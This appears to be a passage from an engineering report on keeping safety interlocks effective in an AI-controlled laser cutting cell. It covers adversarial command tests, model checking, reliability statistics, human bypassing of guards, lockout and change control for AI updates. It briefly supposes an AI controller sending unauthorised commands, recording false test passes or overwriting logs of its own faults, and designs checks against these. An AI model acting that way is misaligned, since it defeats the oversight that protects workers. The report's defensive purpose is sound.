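Faults can also depend on the order of commands, and nobody can try every order. A test program can instead send random sequences for several days, mixed with cut-off messages, text in place of numbers, duplicates and thousands of commands per second. It should record the starting value of its random number generator so engineers can replay a sequence that causes a fault.

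During the flood of commands, the tester opens the door and measures the stopping time again. If it has risen from 100 to 400 milliseconds, the safety circuit shares something with the control system, such as a network or an overloaded processor. The tester can also tell an AI agent to turn on the dummy load without permission, which may reveal routes that random commands would take years to find. The filter for trapped-ion experiments underwent similar adversarial tests.

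#### Commands around the moment of approval

The Therac-25 fault appeared only when an operator edited a treatment within about eight seconds, so the tests also have to cover timing. A test program can send "beam on" once per trial, shifting the command in 5-millisecond steps from half a second before the operator releases the button to half a second after. The 201 trials take about 34 minutes at ten seconds each. The same program should send commands just as the door opens and as each timer runs out. It should also try to change one coordinate of the plan after the display reads the program and before the operator presses the button.

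These tests would probably reveal a gap in the laser cell's design. If a "beam on" signal from an earlier job is still present when the operator releases the button, the beam starts as soon as the contactors close. The interlock has worked correctly, since both command and permission are present, but the operator may have expected to see the arm move into position first. The designer can prevent this by making the relay accept a confirmation only while "beam on" is absent. The AI controller could then block a confirmation by keeping "beam on" present, but it could not create one.

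### Testing whether approvers refuse bad plans

The electrical tests don't show whether the operator will refuse a bad plan. The workshop can test this by locking off the laser and mixing good plans with ones that contain the planted errors suggested earlier. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a mirrored bracket, a hole from an old drawing or a path that crosses a clamp. The workshop should tell operators that it plants errors, but not when it will do so.

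If every tenth plan in the test is wrong, operators stay alert and catch more errors than they would in everyday work. At the assumed real rate of one in 500, collecting 60 wrong plans would take 30,000 reviews. One in 50 is a reasonable compromise that needs 3,000 reviews, or nearly 17 hours at 20 seconds each. The workshop should spread the reviews over whole shifts so that operators see some of the wrong plans when they are tired.

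If an operator refuses 48 of the 60 wrong plans, the observed rate is 80%, and the true rate probably lies between 68% and 88%. The result needs a pass mark, which can come from the earlier cost calculation. With one wrong plan in 500, a €400 sheet and a 33-cent check, the confirmation pays for itself if the operator catches at least

0.33 × 500 / 400 ≈ 41%

of wrong plans. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment, who refused about 14% of dangerous commands, would have failed. The workshop should also count how many good plans operators refuse, since anyone can catch every error by refusing everything.

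### Checking interlock logic mathematically

A test covers only the cases that someone tries. Model checking is a mathematical method that covers every case in a model of the program. The engineer writes a requirement as a formula, such as

contactors energised ⇒ door closed AND emergency stop closed AND confirmation given

A program called a model checker then searches for any combination of inputs that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it prints the combination as a counterexample.

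The laser cell's relay has so few inputs that an engineer can check its logic on paper. A programmable safety controller may have hundreds. A CERN presentation on test benches for superconducting magnets describes a safety program with 2,000 lines of code and 240 on/off inputs, which have about 10⁷² combinations. Engineers checked around 30 requirements, at one to two minutes each, and found mistakes in both the specification and the program.

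#### What CERN found in its access system

The personnel protection system of the Super Proton Synchrotron, a CERN accelerator, keeps people and the beam apart in 16 access zones. The zones share a program but have different doors and settings, so engineers learn little about the other zones from testing one. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) describes using PLCverif, a tool CERN developed, to check parts of the program.

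The first reported function decides whether all the doors and emergency handles in a zone are safe. Its inputs and settings have about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations, and the tool took 41 seconds to prove the requirement for all of them. This is possible because a model checker can handle whole groups of cases at once. For example, you can tell that "door closed AND confirmed" implies "door closed" without trying each combination.

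In another function, which controls the change between beam and access modes, the tool found that a formula in the specification lacked a variable. It also found that the program left out some of the required conditions for releasing an access key. CERN corrected the program before the system went into service. But some other functions had too many possible states for the tool to check, and Fernández and colleagues present the method as a complement to laboratory tests.

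#### A complete program, and its hidden parts

At GSI, a research centre in Germany, a similar access system will protect people at the FAIR accelerator. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN verified the system's complete safety program. Separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the proofs.

The program used ready-made functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. One of them, FDBACK, works like the laser cell's feedback check and raises an error if the feedback does not match the command within a set time. The team ran it in the manufacturer's simulator, wrote about 100 lines of code that behaved the same way, and verified that code against the recorded results. This is sensible, but the copy is known to match FDBACK only in the situations the team simulated.

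Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement rather than a bug. For example, one rule might switch an output on when signal A is present and another might switch it off when signal B is present, with no rule for when both are present. The output then depends on the order of two lines in the program. CERN (2016) reports that, at the plant where it tests its superconducting magnets, engineers recognised a misunderstood requirement while still specifying the requirements.

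#### Limits of the proof

*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a successor to PLCverif, distinguishes bounded checks from proofs that hold however long the program runs. A safety controller repeats its program in short cycles, and a bounded check covers only a fixed number of them. If each cycle takes 100 milliseconds, the laser cell's eight-minute timer runs out after 4,800 cycles. A bounded check of 100 cycles covers only the first ten seconds, so it would miss a mistake in how the timer ends a cut.

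For an AI-controlled machine, the engineer should let the verification tool give every software command any value at any moment. An unbounded proof then covers every sequence the AI controller could send, including those that random tests miss. The proof does not cover a welded contact, two wires in the wrong terminals or a requirement that nobody wrote down. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also point out that the verification tool itself may have bugs.

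### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose the laser cell passes all these tests and runs for a month without a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3. The rate is therefore below 3/*T* with 95% confidence, by the same rule used earlier for person-detecting cameras.

| Time without a failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Highest PL whose failure rate this shows |
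|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 × 10⁻³ | None |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 3.4 years | 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 34 years | 10⁻⁵ | b |
| 114 years | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| 340 years | 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3,400 years | 10⁻⁷ | e |

Even a year of operation without a failure would not show that the interlock meets the failure rate for PL a. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence, which raises the figure in the last row to about 5,200 years.

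They also warn that for software the calculation is valid only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. In some programs, a rare combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. Even a long test record cannot reveal the resulting failure if that combination never occurred. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

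This condition is hard to meet with an AI controller, because the controller's commands may change with every job. The problem is much smaller for the contactor circuit than for the gateway, because the circuit depends only on whether the "beam on" command is present.

Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied a common prediction model to data from an experimental program, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, far stricter than PL e. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Experiments also cannot show that two separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, so a designer cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities.

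Tests are still good at finding common faults. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), who study self-driving cars, combine test results with what engineers knew beforehand, because road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles. A simplified version works for the laser cell. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the circuit contains a design fault that would cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the fault exists is

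0.1 × e^(−3) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−3)) ≈ 0.55%

If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same test barely reduces the chance, from 10% to 9.97%.

### Arguing from architecture and component data

Engineers therefore test parts instead of waiting for the whole interlock to fail. A contactor wears out through use, so a test rig can switch it every two seconds and reach 1.3 million operations in 30 days. Manufacturers can run many samples until they fail. The designer combines these data with the circuit's structure, as in the earlier calculation for the laser cell. DGUV follows the same steps for a paper-cutting guillotine and obtains 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, just within PL e.

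This makes the calculation practical, but it relies on values that nobody has measured for the particular machine. One is β, the share of dangerous failures that disable both channels. The laser cell's total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ uses the standard's value of 2%. If β were ten times higher, at 20%, for both the contactors and the button, the total would be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, still within PL e. At 25% it would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d.

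A more serious objection is that the calculation covers parts that wear out or break, but not design mistakes. Ladkin and Littlewood criticise IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, on similar grounds. The standard sets a reliability target for a safety function, but it recommends software development methods instead of requiring anyone to show that the software meets its share of that target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

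Strigini (2025) argues in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, and not because of human wickedness. AECL's unexplained figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 was an extreme case, but a careful analysis can also miss something.

The objection is much weaker for the laser cell's circuit than for software, because an engineer can trace every wire and test every listed fault. It still affects how much weight the calculated figure deserves. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis has missed a serious design fault, which would cause a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. This possibility adds

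10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

to the expected failure rate, about eight times the calculated total. An outside reviewer who halves the chance of such an oversight removes 5 × 10⁻⁸. Contactors that last twice as long remove only 0.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the workshop should spend its money on the reviewer first.

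## Keeping the interlock in force: bypassing, maintenance and AI updates

A technician with a spare actuator can disable the laser cell's door switch in a minute, and the cell will then cut steel with the door open, even though its interlock is calculated to fail dangerously only about once in 80 million hours. ISO calls this "defeat" when it is reasonably foreseeable and takes only bare hands or readily available objects. Its examples include coins, string, adhesive tape, spare actuators and untracked spare keys.

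### How often people bypass safeguards

Germany's accident insurers made the first large study of bypassing. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about a thousand safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the experts' estimate that metalworking companies had bypassed 14% of their protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports that half of the bypassed machines carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets European law.

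A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. In wood and metal companies, the estimated total was 39.6%.

These figures do not show whether bypassing has declined. The 2006 study counted devices and the later one counted machines, so the later study counts a machine with five guards as bypassed even if only one guard is. Both rely on estimates, and DGUV recruited many respondents at safety fairs and through social media, where people who worry about bypassing are easier to find. Of those respondents, 57% thought bypassing had become less common over the previous decade and 19% thought it had become more common.

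The reasons for bypassing safeguards are clearer. When asked when people do it most, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting, 52% setup and 51% repair. In all three tasks, someone needs to watch the machine move from close by. People usually bypassed movable guards, which makes the door switch in the laser cell more vulnerable than the confirmation button.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware of the bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, it affected 33% of machines, and 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by it. Elsewhere, the figures were 23% and 18%. Company size may explain part of the difference, because small firms tolerate bypassing more and also do it more. Manufacturers also set a bad example, since 21% of respondents had known a manufacturer's own staff to bypass a safeguard, and some machines arrived with spare actuators.

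### Removing the reason to bypass

ISO devotes a clause and an annex of the 2024 edition of its interlock standard to people's motivation for bypassing. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* sets out the procedure from the previous edition in four steps:

1. Choose a suitable interlock and mount it properly.
2. Work out whether anyone would gain by bypassing it.
3. If so, remove the gain by changing the design or adding a special operating mode.
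4. If some gain remains, make bypassing harder.

For step 2, the designer fills in a table. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) reproduces a version with a row for each task, such as setup, clearing swarf or measuring a part. The designer notes which operating modes allow the task and whether it is possible without a bypass, then rates the benefit of a bypass, from none to substantial, under headings such as speed, visibility, less walking and fewer interruptions.

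The laser cell's panels are light-tight, so watching a cut would score high for visibility as a reason to open the door. A camera inside the cell removes that reason. The technician cannot align the beam with the door shut, so the cell needs a setup mode with a weak pointer beam and an enabling device.

DGUV recommends that people who know how the machine operates make this assessment, and they can repeat it once the machine is in service. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* describes a trial of an extended version for machines in use. Five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines in Quebec and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. The practitioners found the tool usable, but the trial did not measure whether bypassing fell.

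For step 4, *Design and selection of interlocking devices in accordance with EN ISO 14119* (Görnemann, 2016) lists measures such as mounting a switch out of reach, hiding it, fixing it so that nobody can detach it, or adding a second device and comparing the two. Switch makers supply single-use screws to prevent detachment, but machine makers usually leave them out, according to DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025). Fortress Safety, which sells interlocks, warns that making bypassing harder only moves the problem elsewhere if the motive remains. The survey answers about troubleshooting and setup support this.

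The control system can also detect a bypass by checking that the door switch opens as often as the work requires. An operator has to open the laser cell's door to change each sheet, so the safety relay can block a new confirmation unless the door circuit has opened since the last one. A spare actuator left in the switch would then stop production after one sheet, and removing and reinserting it for every sheet is more trouble than shutting the door.

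European manufacturers do not yet get the full legal benefit of following the new edition. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, a lawsuit by ISO and IEC over free access to standards was still delaying the edition's listing in the EU's Official Journal in August 2026.

### Whether AI requests add to the temptation

The German surveys did not cover AI-controlled machines, but their findings suggest that frequent confirmation requests would increase the incentive to bypass. The 2006 researchers found a surprising number of bypasses in automatic mode, where confirmations occur, and the standard's table lists fewer interruptions as a benefit.

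The more confirmations the machine requires, the more time an operator saves by bridging the button. With one 20-second confirmation per sheet, bridging the button saves 13 minutes per shift. If the AI controller replans after every poor cut and requires five confirmations per sheet, bridging the button saves 67 minutes. If every cut needed its own press, somebody would soon build a device to press the button automatically.

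Operators can also bypass a confirmation by pressing the button without reading the prompt. The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that this is more common than bypassing the hardware.

The gateway can limit requests to, for example, one every five minutes. When the AI controller reaches the limit, the cell waits while an engineer finds out why the controller is sending so many requests. Removing the confirmation would save time but leave the irreversible cut unchecked.

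### A death behind an interlocked gate

In July 1984, a robot killed a die-cast operator at an American factory, although nobody had tampered with its interlock. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) describes a robot that took castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a trim press about once a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood around the robot, but it left gaps of 32 inches (81 centimetres) beside the gate and 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the far end of the rail.

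The operator, who was 34 and had 15 years' experience, went in with an air gun, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor. He either climbed the rail or walked through a gap. The gate stayed shut, so the robot kept running, and its rear end pinned him against a steel pole. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) says he apparently thought this spot was safe because it was outside the arm's working zone. The pole was a type of safeguard meant to restrict the arm if the robot went out of control.

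The robot stalled against his chest and kept pushing. A colleague at the next station heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing had to use one from another robot to free the man, who died five days later.

NIOSH gave too little weight to the design. It concluded that the worker's behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier and colleagues had warned him about going inside. But scrap collected where the robot moved, opening the gate would have stopped production, and the gap beside the gate was as wide as a doorway. The company later closed the gaps with a fence. NIOSH also recommended motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup to interlocked gates.

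Before the laser cell enters service, someone should walk round it and try to get in without opening the door, including through conveyor openings and removable panels. The workshop should also practise freeing a trapped person. When a robot crushed Kenji Urada in Japan in 1981, his colleagues did not know how to switch it off, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*.

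NIOSH advised trainers to tell workers that a robot repeating one motion may later move differently. The warning matters more with an AI controller, because the arm can stay out of a corner while handling a hundred sheets and then sweep through it on the next.

Someone may also be out of sight behind a shut gate. According to Pilz's *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025), gates that people can walk through now need a means of escape, and also a manual reset or presence detection if the machine could start unexpectedly.

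### Lockout during maintenance

Suppose a technician enters the laser cell to replace a motor cable and relies on the open door to keep the power off, although anyone could close it. A colleague who thinks the cell is empty shuts the door, presses reset and confirms the next sheet. The interlock works correctly and lets the power come back on, because every condition it checks is met.

The US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, deals with this by giving each worker physical control over the energy. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolation under the rule. Workers need a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a manually operated disconnect switch or a valve. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

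1. Tell everyone affected and shut the machine down normally.
2. Operate every isolating device, including those for compressed air and hydraulics.
3. Fit a personal lock to each one.
4. Release or restrain stored energy, such as a raised arm or a charged capacitor.
5. Check that the isolation has worked before starting the repair.

Each worker normally removes their own lock, after checking that the tools are out and everyone is clear. If three people work in the laser cell, the isolator carries three locks and the power stays off until the last lock is removed. An AI controller that needs power for a diagnostic test has to wait until the workers have cleared the cell and removed their locks. The workers must then isolate the machine again before they resume work.

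The rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect people effectively. Rockwell Automation notes that guard gates and light curtains can allow such tasks without lockout, but that people are still confused about which tasks are exempt. In the laser cell, lifting out a loose offcut could qualify, but replacing a contactor would not.

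### How often to test a safeguard that rarely acts

The door and contactors of the laser cell operate with every sheet, so many faults show up quickly. The oxygen sensor that closes the nitrogen valve may not be triggered for months, and it could be broken for most of that time. For such a safeguard, the probability that it fails when needed is a more useful measure than its failure rate per hour.

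Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that normal operation does not reveal, and *T* the time between proof tests. The probability that the safeguard has failed by time *t* after a test is about λ*t*. It rises from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives:

| Proof test | *T* | Average probability | Fails about once in |
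|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,760 hours | 0.0044 | 230 demands |
| Monthly | 730 hours | 0.00037 | 2,700 demands |
| Weekly | 168 hours | 0.00008 | 12,000 demands |

If nitrogen builds up twice a year, a sensor tested yearly would miss a buildup about once in 114 years, and one tested monthly about once in 1,400 years.

The formula assumes that each test reveals every hidden fault. A test button on the sensor may check only the relay and not the part that reacts to oxygen. Suppose the button reveals 90% of the faults and the rest stay hidden for the sensor's 20-year life. The average probability with monthly tests is then

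0.9 × 0.00037 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 / 2 ≈ 0.009

which is twice as bad as one complete test a year. The technician should therefore expose the sensor to low-oxygen test gas and check that the valve closes.

Testing can also leave a safeguard disabled. If a technician forgets to remove a test bridge once in 1,000 tests, and nobody notices until the next test, the safeguard's average probability of failing when needed rises by 0.001, however often it is tested. With monthly tests, that is nearly three times the risk from the sensor's own faults. DGUV recommends that service staff and the operator go through a machine-specific checklist together after maintenance and countersign it.

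Görnemann says that guards people rarely open need tests as often as contactors do, which is monthly at PL e and yearly at PL d with category 3. He recommends that the control system prompt for each test and block operation until the machine has passed. The AI controller can schedule the test, but it should not be able to record a pass.

### Changing the AI without weakening the safeguards

A conventional laser cutter may run the same software for years, but an AI controller can get a new model, prompt or tool in an afternoon, and a supplier may update a hosted model remotely. An update can change how many of the controller's plans are wrong, whether the operator notices the errors, and which commands the controller has access to, even though the contactors stay the same.

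The workshop can match the tests to each type of change:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Reference jobs in simulation, commands around the moment of approval, planted errors with the operators | Process engineer and cell supervisor |
| New prompt or saved instructions | Reference jobs, including ones that earlier versions got wrong | Process engineer and cell supervisor |
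| New driver or gateway limit | Values just inside and outside the limit; cancel stored approvals | An engineer who did not write the limit, and the supervisor |
| New tool or command | Classify the command, then send it in every machine state with permissions missing | Safety engineer and supervisor |
| New layout, fixture or sheet size | Risk assessment, search for gaps, stopping times, affected fault tests | Safety engineer and supervisor |
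| New safety wiring or safety program | Full validation of every affected safety function | Independent reviewer and safety engineer |

A new command adds 105 cases to the test of every command in every state, and at two seconds each they take three and a half minutes. A new model needs more testing. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one plan in 500 is wrong, the workshop must check 1,500 reference plans and find no errors. It can run old drawings overnight in simulation and compare the paths with cuts it knows to be right. Even then, the operators should measure the first sheet of each job for a few weeks, because new drawings may expose new errors.

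Operators need fresh planted errors because a new model may make different mistakes. Someone who has learned to look for mirrored brackets may overlook a missing hole.

The workshop should choose a model version that the supplier promises not to alter, and send it the same 20 drawings every morning. If the plans suddenly differ by more than usual, production should stop until someone finds out why. Going back to an old version also counts as a change, because the prompt and limits may have changed since it was last used.

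Anyone responsible should be able to tighten a limit immediately, but loosening one should wait for the tests and both signatures. The AI controller may draft a change or run simulations, but it should not sign. A key switch on the gateway can prevent the controller from installing anything itself.

European law already requires machinery to keep records of interventions and safety software versions. For an AI-controlled machine, a useful log also contains:

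- the model version, prompt, tools and limits in force for each job
- the reason for each change, the test results and the people who signed
- what the display showed for each request, who decided and how long they took
- contactor and beam states from sensors that the AI controller cannot influence
- every bypass, with its reason, substitute protection, start time and end time

The log should be on a computer that the AI controller cannot write to, because a faulty controller could otherwise overwrite the only evidence of its fault.

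### Signs of decay

A supervisor who reads the log every week can often notice that a safeguard is weakening before an accident happens. Most warning signs can also have a harmless explanation, so the supervisor needs to check each one.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates rise | The AI controller makes fewer mistakes | Plant wrong plans and count how many the operator refuses |
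| Reviews get shorter | The jobs have become simpler | Compare times for the same type of job |
| Confirmations come at very regular intervals | Identical sheets take the same time | Look for a device pressing the button |
| The door opens less often than the sheet count requires | Someone miscounted the sheets | Inspect the switch for a spare actuator |
| The interlock stops tripping | The machine has become more reliable | Trip it on purpose |
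| A temporary override outlasts its end date | A spare part is late | Stop the cell until the supervisor removes or renews it |

A few shifts of approval records can be enough to justify checking whether an operator is still reviewing plans. An operator who normally refuses 2% of plans, including some good ones, has a chance of 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, of approving 200 in a row. At 40 plans per shift, the supervisor would notice such a run after five shifts. If the average review time has also fallen from 20 seconds to four, the operator has probably stopped reading the plans, and the workshop should reduce the number of requests or rotate the job before blaming the operator.

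Permanent overrides need the firmest response because they also endanger people who don't know about them. Each override should have a named owner and a hardware timer that ends it. If people use the same override every week, the machine probably lacks an operating mode they need, and the designer should add it.
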